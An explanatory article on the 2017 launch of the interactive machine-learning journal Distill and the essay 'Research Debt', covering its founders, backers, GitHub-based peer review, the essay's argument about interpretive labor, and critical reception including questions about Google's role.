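# The launch of the journal Distill and the essay "Research Debt", March 2017

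## What was launched in March 2017, and who backed it?

Distill was an online scientific journal for clear, often interactive explanations of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, launched it publicly on 20 March 2017. The AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind announced their support the same day, as did YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. On 22 March Olah and Carter published an essay in the journal, "Research Debt", arguing that explaining and refining ideas is itself research and deserves recognition as such, some of which they were trying to provide through the journal.

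Its absence had to do with how the field published. Machine-learning researchers sent their best papers mainly to a few annual conferences, and usually also posted them on arXiv, a free server where papers appear without waiting for peer review. They had many less formal outlets too. DeepMind's post on the launch, *Distill* (Mohamed and King, 2017), lists surveys, posters, blog posts, videos, demos, podcasts and interviews among them. But the outlets that helped a career published PDFs, a format that imitates the printed page, and anyone who wanted moving, clickable diagrams mostly had to put them on a personal or company blog. Blog posts weren't peer reviewed, so a hiring committee had little reason to count one as a publication, however many people had learned the subject from it.

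Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, the announcement on Google's research blog, gave two causes. No venue in the field was devoted to this kind of work, and the traditional venues could not support interactive diagrams because of their medium. The second is hard to dispute. The first is a little too strong if it covers all explanation, since journals had long printed survey articles, which explain existing work. The missing venue was one for explanation that needed a web browser. Distill's About page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, described a workaround. Researchers could wrap an unconventional piece of work in a "proxy paper", a conventional article that exists so that others have something to cite. The editors objected that this "multiplies effort and divides attention".

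### An article the reader can operate

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) was one of Distill's earliest interactive articles. These are web articles with diagrams the reader can manipulate, for instance by changing a model's settings and watching the result. The article is about t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008 for drawing a flat map of data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Each data point becomes a dot, and the algorithm tries to place the dots so that the map is faithful to the original arrangement. The maps are attractive but easy to misread. They depend heavily on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. Van der Maaten and Hinton had described the method as fairly robust to changes in perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50.

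Wattenberg and colleagues test this on made-up data whose true shape they know. They start with two well-separated clusters. Within the recommended perplexity range, the map shows two clusters, though their shapes vary considerably. At perplexity 2 local variations dominate, and at 100 the clusters merge. When they make one cluster ten times as dispersed as the other, the two look about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adapts its measure of distance to local density and so expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. The map can also misrepresent distances between clusters. With three clusters of 50 points each, one pair five times as far apart as another, perplexity 50 shows the spacing well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the values they try does. The worst case is pure noise, for which they draw 500 random points from a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions.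 At perplexity 2, the map shows what look like dramatic clusters, which a scientist looking for structure might well believe are real.

A printed paper could teach much of this lesson, and the article does include still pictures for several perplexity values side by side. Its interactive diagrams also let a doubtful reader choose another value and run the algorithm, which print could not do. They use a small program library that Andrej Karpathy wrote. Web publication also made the article easy to correct. An amendment on 18 October 2016 dealt with the case where perplexity exceeds the number of points, after van der Maaten pointed out the problem.

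In *Distill*, the YC Research announcement, Nielsen (2017) described a larger aim. Ideally, an article would combine explanation, code, data and visualisation in a single environment, where people could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. Nielsen thought "readers" was no longer a sufficient word for these people. Researchers might one day do exploratory work inside such an article. Nielsen acknowledged that this was an aspiration. The articles on the site in March 2017 were expositions, which Nielsen thought were good, and a step towards that aim.

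Distill already had four articles at its March 2017 launch because it had been publishing informally since September 2016. That date comes from its issue numbers, which the editors say in *Information for Archivists & Librarians* they matched to calendar months. The first issue is volume 1, issue 9, and issues for October and December followed. Besides the t-SNE article, Distill lists one by Olah and Carter on attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network concentrate on part of its input; one by Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Olah on the checkerboard patterns that appear in images made by neural networks; and one by Carter, David Ha, Ian Johnson and Olah on a network that produces handwriting. In the handwriting article, readers can feed in examples and watch the network's internal activity in real time.

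Three of these four articles had at least one of the two editors as an author, and the fourth acknowledges Carter's design and editorial help. So on its opening day, Distill was closer to a demonstration by two people and their collaborators than to a journal with a stream of submissions.

### Why Olah gave up a successful blog

Olah needed a new outlet less than most, since people had read the articles on Olah's personal site more than two million times and universities around the world used some of them in courses. On launch day, Olah (2017) announced on the site that the deep-learning articles there would stop. The explanation began, "I've had a lot of insecurity about my work." As far as Olah could tell, Olah's main contribution to the field was knowing how to draw as well as understanding machine learning, and explaining other people's discoveries felt secondary for someone whose job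 was research. This worry had become acute about a year before the launch, and the idea of research debt began as Olah's response to it. That origin helps explain why the essay dwells so much on recognition, though it doesn't count against the idea.

Olah had found that others shared the doubt and felt the same pressure to work on something else. There were good jobs for people who excelled at explanation, but the routes to them were "unofficial and invisible from the outside", so trying to make a career of it was a big risk. Olah wanted a journal that would make the work a real academic contribution and a prize to honour the best of it. Olah put $25,000 into the prize.

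Credit for collaborators was another reason. Olah wrote that a personal blog always gives most of the credit to its owner, while a company's blog excludes outsiders and often plays down the individuals who did the work. Distill would list authors and affiliations at the top, as a conventional paper does, and otherwise be unobtrusive.

The remaining reason was that publishing technical writing elsewhere would let Olah use the personal site for personal writing again. Most of the blog articles had taken between 50 and 200 hours to write, and Olah felt bound to match that standard, which ruled out posting a passing thought. Olah also felt it was a kind of abuse to use an audience that had come for deep learning as a platform for other subjects, such as Olah's strong views on animal welfare.

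Only the wish for legitimacy called for a journal. A shared website would have accommodated the collaborators, and almost any other address would have given Olah some distance from the blog. Neither would have made an explanation a publication that universities recognise, and much of Distill's design makes sense as an effort to gain that recognition.

### The journal, the prize and the tools

Carter and Olah announced three things together: a research journal, prizes for outstanding work, and tools for making interactive articles.

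The journal had an ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical in library catalogues, and the editors had registered it with CrossRef, the body through which publishers give each article a permanent identifier, or DOI. Nielsen explained that this was meant to get articles into Google Scholar, the search engine for academic literature, and so help their authors get credit. Authors had to release their work under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse it if they name the source. Nielsen also promised original research alongside exposition, although everything on the site at that point was exposition.

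Distill conducted peer review on GitHub, a service where programmers store code and track changes to it. According to the current version of Distill's submission guide, an author creates a repository for the article, which can stay private during review, and gives the reviewers access. Reviewers post their objections as "issues", which programmers also use to report bugs. They judge the quality of the communication as well as the science. When Distill publishes the article, it makes the repository public, so anyone can read the reviews and raise further issues. If the author doesn't answer a serious issue, the editors may display it in the article's margin. This process did not apply to the first four articles, which the editors reviewed informally, without a written policy.

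In the early period the editors also coached authors through the diagrams and the writing, which journals seldom do, because they knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for such articles. Distill (2018), an editorial update, reports that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of the editors' ordinary jobs.

The second part, the Distill Prize, was to be an annual award of $10,000 for outstanding explanations of machine learning. Work published anywhere could win it, and the prize was legally separate from the journal.

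The main tool was the Distill template, a free web-page design with the code behind it. According to Distill's guide for authors, a writer starts with an ordinary web page, adds a line that loads the template's script, and lists the title, authors and affiliations in a block at the top. The script then adds Distill's styling and functions in the writer's browser, so the writer can preview the article without a web server while working on it. The template handled the layout and standard academic features, but it saved authors much less work on the diagrams, which someone still had to design and program.

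### Who gave what

Google Brain's contribution was the largest and the least formal. It employed both editors, Olah and Carter, who announced the journal on Google's research blog under their Google job titles. Wattenberg and colleagues also credit the Google Brain team with making their t-SNE article possible. By the journal's own account, however, Google did not pay Olah and Carter to be editors. When Distill closed in 2021, it described their help to authors as work done "in a volunteer capacity", in addition to their regular duties.

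In OpenAI's announcement, *Distill*, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI, would sit on the journal's steering committee and that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was helping to fund the prize. Brockman seems to have contributed as an individual. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, which records its own contribution, lists the other funders as Olah, Brockman, Jeff Dean of Google, and DeepMind. DeepMind is the only AI company on the list.

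DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave money to the prize in its own name. Its researcher Shakir Mohamed joined the steering committee. YC Research contributed one of its research fellows, Michael Nielsen, who also joined the committee. Nielsen mentioned no money from YC Research in his announcement.

Carter and Olah had promised a committee of leaders from both machine learning and user-interface design. The design members included Mike Bostock, creator of the data-visualisation library d3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*, according to Packt Hub's *Momentum works*. The machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow also served on the committee. The committee helped find an independent "acting editor" whenever Olah or Carter had a conflict of interest, which happened often in such a small field. The editors' 2018 update thanks Goodfellow in particular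 for his patient help with this.

Carter and Olah, who worked at Google, founded Distill. A common summary says that OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research established it, which overstates what the three did and leaves out Google. The summary probably comes from Carter and Olah's announcement, which used the phrase "in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research, and others" but also called Distill "an independent organization". Mohamed and King also used the word "independent" and presented DeepMind as a supporter. Brockman and Karpathy wrote of supporting the launch, and Nielsen named Olah and Carter as the founding editors and the main force behind both the idea and its execution. In the acknowledgements of their 2016 t-SNE article, Wattenberg and colleagues had already thanked Olah and Carter "for creating this platform".

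Distill was independent in the sense that no company published it. Its publisher was the Distill Working Group, a group of machine-learning researchers based mostly in San Francisco. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a critic suggested that Google had legal reasons for not claiming Distill as its own. The launch announcements support a narrower concern, because the only money the backers mentioned in them was for the prize, and none of the backers promised to keep the journal running if its volunteer editors stopped.

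## What does "Research Debt" argue, and does the argument hold?

Olah and Carter gave their reasons for building all this in *Research Debt* (2017), which Olah mainly wrote and Carter illustrated. They compare research to climbing a mountain. In most subjects, a newcomer must first climb through earlier work, learning results and techniques and slowly gaining intuition. At the top, the newcomer adds a few stones, making the mountain a little higher for the next person. Mathematicians have done this for centuries, and their peaks are now so numerous and steep that nobody could climb them all in a lifetime.

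People expect the climb to be hard, and some treat it as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter think it could be "massively easier" if researchers built paths and staircases, meaning outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. They go further: "The climb isn't progress: the climb is a mountain of debt." If many explanations are worse than they could be, the climb could be easier. But it would be nothing but debt only if a subject had no difficulty of its own, and they don't try to show that.

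Olah and Carter borrow the word "debt" from software. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that gets a program working sooner but causes trouble later. Researchers do something similar when they publish a rough idea and move on. Olah and Carter accept that a young idea naturally goes through a stage of debt, as an engineering prototype does, but they object that researchers so often stop there.

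The comparison to technical debt is loose in one respect. A software team that takes a shortcut usually has to work with the resulting code, while a researcher who publishes an unclear paper already understands the idea and leaves the difficulty to later readers. Pollution might have been a closer comparison, since it also mostly harms people who didn't cause it.

### Four forms of debt

Poor exposition, in Olah and Carter's list, means that an important idea has no good explanation, so everyone who learns it has to struggle. One of their references, Chow's *A beginner's guide to forcing* (2007), gives an example. Paul Cohen introduced forcing in 1963 to prove that the standard axioms of set theory don't imply the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. A mathematician using forcing takes a structure that obeys the axioms and enlarges it by adding a new element,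 built one step at a time to control what will be true in the larger structure. Many textbooks give correct and complete proofs, but forcing was still a mystery to most mathematicians when Chow wrote, and a student who had checked every step could still feel that only a genius would have thought of it. Chow calls this an "open exposition problem", by analogy with an open research problem. Solving it means explaining the subject so clearly that students feel they could have found the results themselves.

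An idea is undigested when nobody has yet found the right language, analogies or ways of thinking for it. The mathematician William Thurston gives a good example of digestion in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1993 essay that Olah and Carter cite. Mathematicians now say "manifold" for a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up. Before they had the word, they had to say that one could introduce coordinates near any particular solution of some equations if at least one of ten determinants was not zero. Thurston isn't sure that the word gave experts any new insight, but thinks it made communication far easier. Olah and Carter believe that good abstractions and notation also help people think.

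The third form is bad abstractions and notation. Researchers often get stuck with the first formalism someone happened to invent. Olah and Carter mention that an object with extra electrons counts as negative, and that "pi is wrong". The second complaint comes from Michael Hartl's *The Tau Manifesto*, which argues that formulas would be simpler with a constant twice as large as pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its radius.

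"Research Debt" argues that experts suffer mostly from noise. A researcher has to pick out the useful papers from countless others, with no easy way to filter or summarise them. Often the reader wants one plain sentence about a paper and struggles to extract it. Authors add to the noise because the simplest way to reach the few interested people is to get everyone's attention, and because the field rewards them for publishing a lot.

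Olah and Carter find it especially insidious that research debt seems normal. They argue that researchers are so used to mediocre explanations that they assume no one can do better, and treat an excellent one as a miracle.

### The cost of understanding one another

The four forms rest on an idea that Olah and Carter call interpretive labor, the effort needed for one person to understand another. An explainer can put in this effort so that the audience hardly notices any difficulty, or do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle. Olah and Carter define research debt as the accumulation of missing interpretive labor.

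The term comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who used it to write about power. Graeber (2012) argues in *Dead zones of the imagination* that where inequality ultimately rests on the threat of force, the powerful don't need to understand the people below them, while those people must constantly imagine what the powerful are thinking. In American television comedies of the 1950s, for instance, men joked that women were impossible to understand. Women with no income of their own had to understand men because they depended on them for money.

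Olah and Carter took the term "interpretive labor" partly from Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Her 2015 post *Interpretive Labor*, on the blog Aceso Under Glass, widened it to include the work of making oneself easier to understand. Newcomers to a field can absorb its jargon, or experts can slow down and explain it. Van Nostrand still thought that the labor nearly always "flows up the gradient of status or privilege". Olah and Carter kept the trade-off but left out her point about status, which was a loss. A celebrated researcher can write obscurely and still find people willing to decode the result, while a graduate student usually can't. When Thurston circulated some course notes, about 1,200 people joined the mailing list, and some of them reported spending three weeks of a seminar on the details of one section. If this is typical, a good deal of research debt will build up around important work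 whose authors have little need to explain it better.

Olah and Carter express the trade-off as a formula in a side note. Suppose N researchers all want to understand one another. Each spends *a* hours explaining an idea once and *b* hours understanding each of the other N − 1 people's ideas, for a total of about *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours per researcher. Each new member therefore adds *b* hours to everyone else's time spent understanding, while the time they spend explaining stays the same. Once the group is too large for people to keep up, they specialise.

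As an invented example, suppose each member of a field produces one write-up and reads everyone else's. A quick write-up takes its author 10 hours and each reader 2, while a careful one takes its author 20 hours and each reader 1. In a group of 11, each member spends 30 hours either way. In a group of 100, each member spends 208 hours if everyone writes quickly and 119 if everyone writes carefully. If nobody can spend more than 120 hours, members can read all of one another's work in a field of up to 56 quick writers or 101 careful ones.

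Olah and Carter don't work out what happens to a single author who decides to take more trouble. The same numbers give the answer for a group of 100:

| One author's total hours | The other 99 write quickly | The other 99 write carefully |
|---|---|---|
| This author writes quickly | 208 | 109 |
| This author writes carefully | 218 | 119 |

Writing carefully takes the author 10 extra hours, whatever the others do, and saves each of the 99 readers an hour. The group gains 89 hours overall, but the author gets none of the benefit. Everyone would be better off if all 100 wrote carefully, yet each of them does best by leaving it to the rest, which economists call a free-rider problem. This is a stronger argument for rewarding explanation than any that Olah and Carter make, because credit worth more than 10 hours' work would change the author's choice, while telling researchers to be clearer would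 not.

"Research Debt" does give one real figure. More than 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so saving each reader a second would save about 28 hours in total (the essay says 30). Olah spent 50 to 200 hours on most posts, and 100,000 readers would together save that much time if each saved between 1.8 and 7.2 seconds. Almost any improvement would do that. If a paper has only 100 readers, each would have to save between half an hour and two hours. That is possible for a hard paper, and some readers would never understand the idea at all from a bad explanation. Still, this much work is easier to justify for ideas that a great many people need than for every paper.

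The formula also assumes that researchers read everyone else's work, which nobody does. Carol Tenopir, Lisa Christian and Jordan Kaufman surveyed researchers internationally, and the abstract of their study at Digital Scholarship gives an average of almost 20 article readings a month in 2018. That is about 240 a year, whether a field publishes a thousand papers or fifty thousand. If people read a fixed number of articles, new colleagues don't add to their reading time, only to the number of papers they never read. The free-rider problem remains after this correction. In the invented example, careful writing is still worth the trouble for any paper with more than 10 readers, however large the field is.

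### How much of the difficulty can anyone remove?

Olah and Carter call the remedy research distillation, and they argue that it involves more than polishing a finished idea. A good explanation often transforms the idea, and finding one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They also think that a researcher who can't explain an idea well often doesn't fully understand it. They therefore argue that one person can't clear a field's debt by writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to refine every idea from scratch, and that researchers can't hand the job to people who know the subject less well.

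Forcing is a hard test of what distillation can do. Cohen's technique was more than forty years old when Chow tackled it, capable people had written many accounts of it, and Chow admits that the new guide doesn't solve the exposition problem either. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022), a later introduction, describes how its author learned forcing alone. The author first read the relevant chapters of an advanced textbook, then found a brief 2014 book by Weaver, and reading that a couple of times "made everything clear". This is one reader, and the textbook chapters may have helped more than the author realized. Even so, the account suggests that the difficulty isn't all in the subject, since the right book can make it clear to someone after half a century of unsatisfying explanations.

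Some of the difficulty will remain even with better explanations. Lucy Keer, a sympathetic reader, concedes in Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) that nobody can range over all of mathematics any more and that this is probably unavoidable. There is too much of it, and better explanations make each topic quicker to learn without reducing the number of topics.

A distiller also cannot make an idea clear to every reader at once. Thurston lists several ways to think of a derivative, among them the slope of a curve, a speed and the best straight-line approximation. He then skips to number 37, a definition in terms of cotangent bundles and flat connections, and remarks that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation". At a workshop in 1980, he found that parts of a proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to analysts, while for other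 parts it was the reverse. So *b*, the effort needed to understand an idea, has no single value, and an author who lowers it for one audience may not lower it much for another.

The argument would be easier to judge if research debt could be measured, but Olah and Carter propose no unit for it and no way to tell whether a field's debt is growing. Technical debt is easier to trace because programmers often admit to a shortcut in a comment beside the code. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) analysed 28,680 such admissions from nine scientific software projects. Scientists don't usually note in their papers that they have explained something badly.

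The nearest substitute is readability, which researchers estimate with formulas based on features such as sentence length and word choice. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, applied such formulas to 709,577 abstracts published in 123 journals between 1881 and 2015. They found a steady decline in readability, which they link to the growing use of general scientific jargon. The trend isn't the same everywhere. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* reports that abstracts in that specialty became very slightly more readable until October 2023 and less readable after that.

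Neither result is strong evidence about research debt, because an abstract can consist of short, common words and still leave the idea obscure. A readability formula may also give a text a worse score for using jargon such as "manifold", even though that word replaced a whole paragraph about determinants and made the idea easier to pass on.

### Why so few researchers do it

Olah and Carter argue that a healthy field needs distillers as well as theorists, experimentalists and research engineers, and that almost nobody was doing the job. They agree that some researchers may be obscure on purpose, to look clever, to hide the fact that a result is dull or not reproducible, or to slow down competitors, but they doubt that these motives drive most good researchers. They also doubt that researchers dislike distilling, because they know of many people who want to do it. They think the problem is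 that researchers gain too little from distilling to justify taking time away from new results, since others don't regard explanation as a real contribution. A would-be distiller therefore has no career path, nowhere to learn the skills and few examples to follow.

The distinction between a lack of reward for clear work and a perverse incentive is smaller than "Research Debt" suggests, because a field that rewards only new results also gives its members an incentive. The distinction still matters for the remedy, since credit for clear work would help people who now get nothing for it but would do little about authors who gain by making their work look difficult.

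Olah and Carter's evidence for the diagnosis is their own experience. They acknowledge this and allow that other fields may differ or that they may not be cynical enough. They cite no survey of researchers, and their sample was probably skewed. Olah had felt the lack of legitimacy personally, and people who talk to a well-known explainer about their careers are more likely than most to want to explain things.

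Thurston's essay contains the best outside evidence, and it only partly supports "Research Debt". Thurston first worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. After Thurston quickly proved several dramatic theorems, mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised others not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston denies that the subject had run out of good questions and gives two other reasons. The first is that the papers were written in a formidable style and assumed background that readers of such a young subject didn't share, which is almost exactly what Olah and Carter call research debt. The second is that the field offered too little to other mathematicians, who want to reach their own understanding and whose careers depend on credit for theorems. Thurston was proving the theorems first, and better-written papers would not have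 left others any more to prove.

Thurston changed his approach in a later subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and the field thrived. He wrote and lectured at length about ways of thinking, and he was slow to publish proofs, which left room for others to find and publish their own. Because both things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the better explanations contributed. It is stronger evidence for what Olah and Carter wrote about recognition. Thurston could work this way because he had an established reputation, and he wanted mathematicians to give credit for a far broader range of work than proving theorems.

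Thurston also had a stake in the argument. His essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on these spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but suggested that his analysis might apply better to other sciences. Their reason was that other sciences have weaker tools for establishing reliability. That is a different problem from bad explanation, so the suggestion gives "Research Debt", which was written by two machine-learning researchers, less support than it may seem to.

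Distillers may lack time and engineering support more than recognition. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) identifies this as a common problem for individual researchers and proposes explanatory components that authors could share and reuse across publications. If researchers mainly want credit, a journal like Distill that offers it should soon receive plenty of good articles, but if they mainly lack time and programming help, many will like the idea of writing for it and few will finish an article.

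## How were the launch and the essay received?

As soon as Distill launched, commenters objected to the time it would take to produce an article. On Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site, a junior academic in machine learning called the first articles "absolutely gorgeous" but planned to "actively discourage" most students from attempting one. The commenter knew no web programming and thought the time "simply not worth it right now", except for a student who already had the skills and was especially keen to use them. Easier tools might make the time worthwhile.

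The Hacker News thread is the fullest record of how people reacted to the launch, but it is weak evidence. It includes only people who chose to comment, and most used pseudonyms, so what they said about their jobs is hard to check. The other records are a Reddit ranking and a few blog posts. Even fewer people wrote about "Research Debt" in 2017, although writers were still using the essay years later.

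### Questions at the launch

Other commenters on Hacker News said an author would also have to learn git (the program behind GitHub), web design and several JavaScript libraries, and then maintain a public repository. One commenter doubted that the editors could make most papers clear, because that often means reorganising the whole paper, and feared that graduate students would end up doing the work when they should be learning to do research.

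Another commenter in the thread defended the trade-off, arguing that researchers already do most of the work of distillation in the course of their research. An article mainly requires them to write it down, the commenter said, so the time per publication compares well with that for new results. But Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, estimated that a Distill article takes about twice as long as a conference paper, both to go from first idea to final draft and to get through review. Greydanus had a good experience with the journal and recommended it, though a student who needs a certain number of papers to get a job would be giving up about two conference papers for one Distill article.

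The editors replied on Hacker News that they would start by offering editorial help. They hoped to later pair machine-learning researchers with people who design data visualisations, and several designers in the thread promptly volunteered. In the very long term, they wanted "research distiller" to become a respected specialism, with grants that would let a research group employ one. This was a reasonable way to divide the labour, but in 2017 only the editorial help existed.

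Commenters also doubted that a Distill article would do much for a researcher's career. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year, and one commenter pointed out that a new journal has no meaningful score for about two years. Researchers with exciting results want a high-impact venue right away, so a new journal struggles to attract the work that would raise its score. The same commenter saw a worse problem in Web of Science, a commercial index that covers only the journals its owner selects, and said that European universities use it to evaluate their staff. A publicly funded researcher who published in a journal outside the index might lose money or a promotion.

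The editors roughly estimated an impact factor of 1.5, based on six citations to four articles, and called it pessimistic because the articles were only a few months old. They also reported about 80 conversations in three weeks, mostly with academic researchers, and an "extremely positive" response. They wrote that they had registered the journal with the Library of Congress and that machine-learning faculty at Stanford, Berkeley, Toronto and Montreal supported it. These signs were encouraging, but the editors had sought out the conversations themselves, and it is easy for an academic to be encouraging. The editors' evidence also did not address the point about Web of Science.

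Two other replies were more encouraging. One commenter wrote that many computer science hiring committees first screen candidates on Google Scholar, which would help Distill because the editors had designed it to appear there. The other reply came from a member of some such committees, who promised to argue for work of this kind if it was good enough.

Another worry was whether the articles would last. The editors replied that they weren't tied to GitHub, that keeping the site online would be cheap even if the journal died, and that they were looking into LOCKSS, a system in which libraries keep copies of electronic journals. Six weeks later, David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, loaded the t-SNE article, turned off the Wi-Fi and found that its interactive examples still worked (Rosenthal, 2017, *Distill: Is This What Journals Should Look Like?*). The browser had downloaded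 the necessary code with the page, so an archive could in principle save the whole article. The Internet Archive's first copy worked only partly, but a copy made with Webrecorder worked fully.

Rosenthal thought Distill did an excellent job within the limits of a web browser, but machine learning often needs far more computing power and data than a reader's laptop can handle. An article that relied on a data centre would be expensive to keep running and impossible to preserve in the same way. Rosenthal also noted that saving an article would not automatically save the discussion about it on GitHub.

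KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, March* listed the announcement fifth among the month's top posts in Reddit's machine-learning forum. That shows interest, though not necessarily among researchers. The top post, "A Super Harsh Guide to Machine Learning", told beginners to start with several chapters of a standard textbook and added, "If you don't understand it, keep reading it until you do." This advice is a clear example of the attitude Olah and Carter criticised in "Research Debt".

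### Was Distill a Google journal?

Rosenthal could not find out who paid for the journal, rather than the prize. He presumed that Google and Y Combinator were sponsoring it to some extent and thought this could raise questions about editorial independence. In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, developed this point into the most detailed criticism of Distill. He published it in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing that he had founded.

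Anderson counted 26 authors across Distill's first ten pieces and found that 21 were Google employees and 12 had been editors of the journal. He could find no record of Distill or its Working Group as a legal entity, although Carter and Olah had called it independent. He also noted that Google owned the web domain. He wrote to the editors and a member of the advisory board, but nobody replied. Anderson found the use of GitHub for peer review intriguing, but he was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal".

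Anderson's 12 editors are only three people. Anderson counted Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once, and Satyanarayan became an editor only two months after the article for which he was counted appeared. Since all three worked at Google Brain, they also account for 12 of the 21 Google employees. Anderson was counting authorships, which can make a few frequent authors look like many people.

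The overlap looks worse, however, when articles are counted. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five pieces for that year, and Olah or Carter was an author of three: "Research Debt", an article on visualising what neural networks respond to, and one on using artificial intelligence to extend human thought. Olah or Carter was also an author of three of the four launch articles, and Anderson counted all three editors as contributors to the only 2018 article published by then. So at least one past, present or future editor was an author of seven of the first ten pieces.

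The prize was open to explanations published anywhere, but Anderson believed that it went to the best papers in Distill, and wondered how that could work when almost half the authors were editors. He also saw little need for the journal, since IEEE, Elsevier and other publishers already had plenty of machine learning journals, though those could not publish interactive articles.

The large share of Google authors may have a more innocent explanation than vanity. The Hacker News commenter who raised the problem of Web of Science had also suggested that industry researchers, who depend less on impact factors, could supply Distill's articles until its score was good enough to attract academics. Anderson's figures are roughly what this would produce after a year, whether or not anyone planned it. Independence is still a concern, because editors were judging work by colleagues at the company that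 employed them, and readers could not easily tell how that company was related to the journal.

One reader pointed out in a comment on Anderson's article that IBM and Bell Labs had published house journals too, and Anderson replied that those journals carried the company's name. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, defended Distill on his own site. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishers and argued that people already took Distill seriously: "Distill doesn't need to adapt. Scholarly publications do." His argument is a fair answer to Anderson's advice that Distill add a management layer and "more of the things publishers do", but it does not address the conflicts of interest. Downes also wrote that Google published Distill, and if a supporter believed that, Anderson had good reason to ask for a clearer account of who ran the journal.

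In their August 2018 update, Distill's editors attributed their frequent conflicts of interest to social ties and considered them typical of a young field. They had needed acting editors so often that they wanted a way to find them without involving the steering committee. They also described a conflict that Anderson had missed, between coaching an author for many hours and then deciding whether to accept the article. Some editors found combining the two roles paralysing.

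The editors changed the review process and planned to recruit more editors, partly to reduce such conflicts. They also hoped to expand cautiously into other disciplines, because machine learning and this style of communication overlapped so little. Their first recruit was Satyanarayan, an expert in data visualisation and in how people use computers. But according to Anderson, Satyanarayan had worked at Google Brain since 2017, so the editors still shared an employer.

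### Who took up "Research Debt"?

James Mullenbach, a newcomer to machine learning, responded to the essay on the day it appeared. In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, Mullenbach (2017) welcomed the journal and thought the essay made good points about the value of explanation, but thought it might not reassure people who feared that someone could "steal" a paper's citations by explaining it better than its authors had. Mullenbach also expected companies to be more willing than universities to hire people to explain and visualise research, so the specialism Olah and Carter wanted could widen the gap between industry and academia.

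The worry about citations implies that explainers might get too much credit, which is compatible with the essay's concern that they get too little. A famous explanation may draw readers away from the original paper, while a hiring committee ignores it because it is a blog post. Distill tried to solve the second problem by making explanations citable, which could make the first one worse.

Lucy Keer, who had trained in physics, responded in June 2017 and wanted the same thing for that field. Her post on Drossbucket consists mostly of passages from the essay with her comments in between. Keer had left academia after her thesis, telling people that she loved physics but was bad at research, and she thought she could have succeeded as a distiller. She admitted that her enthusiasm was mostly self-interest. Hers is only one case, but she is the kind of person Olah and Carter believed research was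 losing.

Keer disagreed slightly with "Research Debt" about what distillers do. She thought they keep returning to the same material because they want to understand it, and that this can lead to original research as well as better explanations of old ideas. She also thought people could start with little effort, by posting half-decent notes online about a badly explained topic. The academics on Hacker News were objecting to the effort of producing a polished interactive article, which takes much more work than such notes.

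In the comments under her post, Keer wrote that once she understands something, it starts to seem obvious or boring and explaining it becomes unpleasant, an obstacle not addressed in the essay. She said more credit might persuade her to explain it anyway, but she preferred the idea of writing while she was still excited about what she was learning.

Some machine-learning researchers also used the essay. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and the Mila research institute, drew on it in 2019 to launch a website where researchers could write candidly about their own past papers. Lowe announced the site in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, which defines "paper debt" as the difference between what a paper's author knows and what a reader can learn from the paper, and calls this a form of research debt.

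Lowe's example was a prizewinning 2017 paper he had co-authored about a neural network for scoring replies in a conversation. The paper disclosed that the network tended to give shorter replies higher scores, but Lowe had left out its poor performance on data from another project. Better writing alone would not have helped readers, because they needed the missing information. Lowe also described research debt as the gap in knowledge between a layperson and an expert, which is much broader than Olah and Carter's definition. In Lowe's sense, a hard subject would have a large debt even if every explanation of it were excellent.

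In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a better-known complaint about machine-learning papers, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised authors for presenting speculation as explanation, obscuring which change to a system had improved its results, using mathematics to impress, and misusing technical terms. They shared Olah and Carter's concern about incentives and wanted more surveys that standardise notation and remove exaggerated claims. They don't cite "Research Debt", so their paper isn't evidence of its influence.

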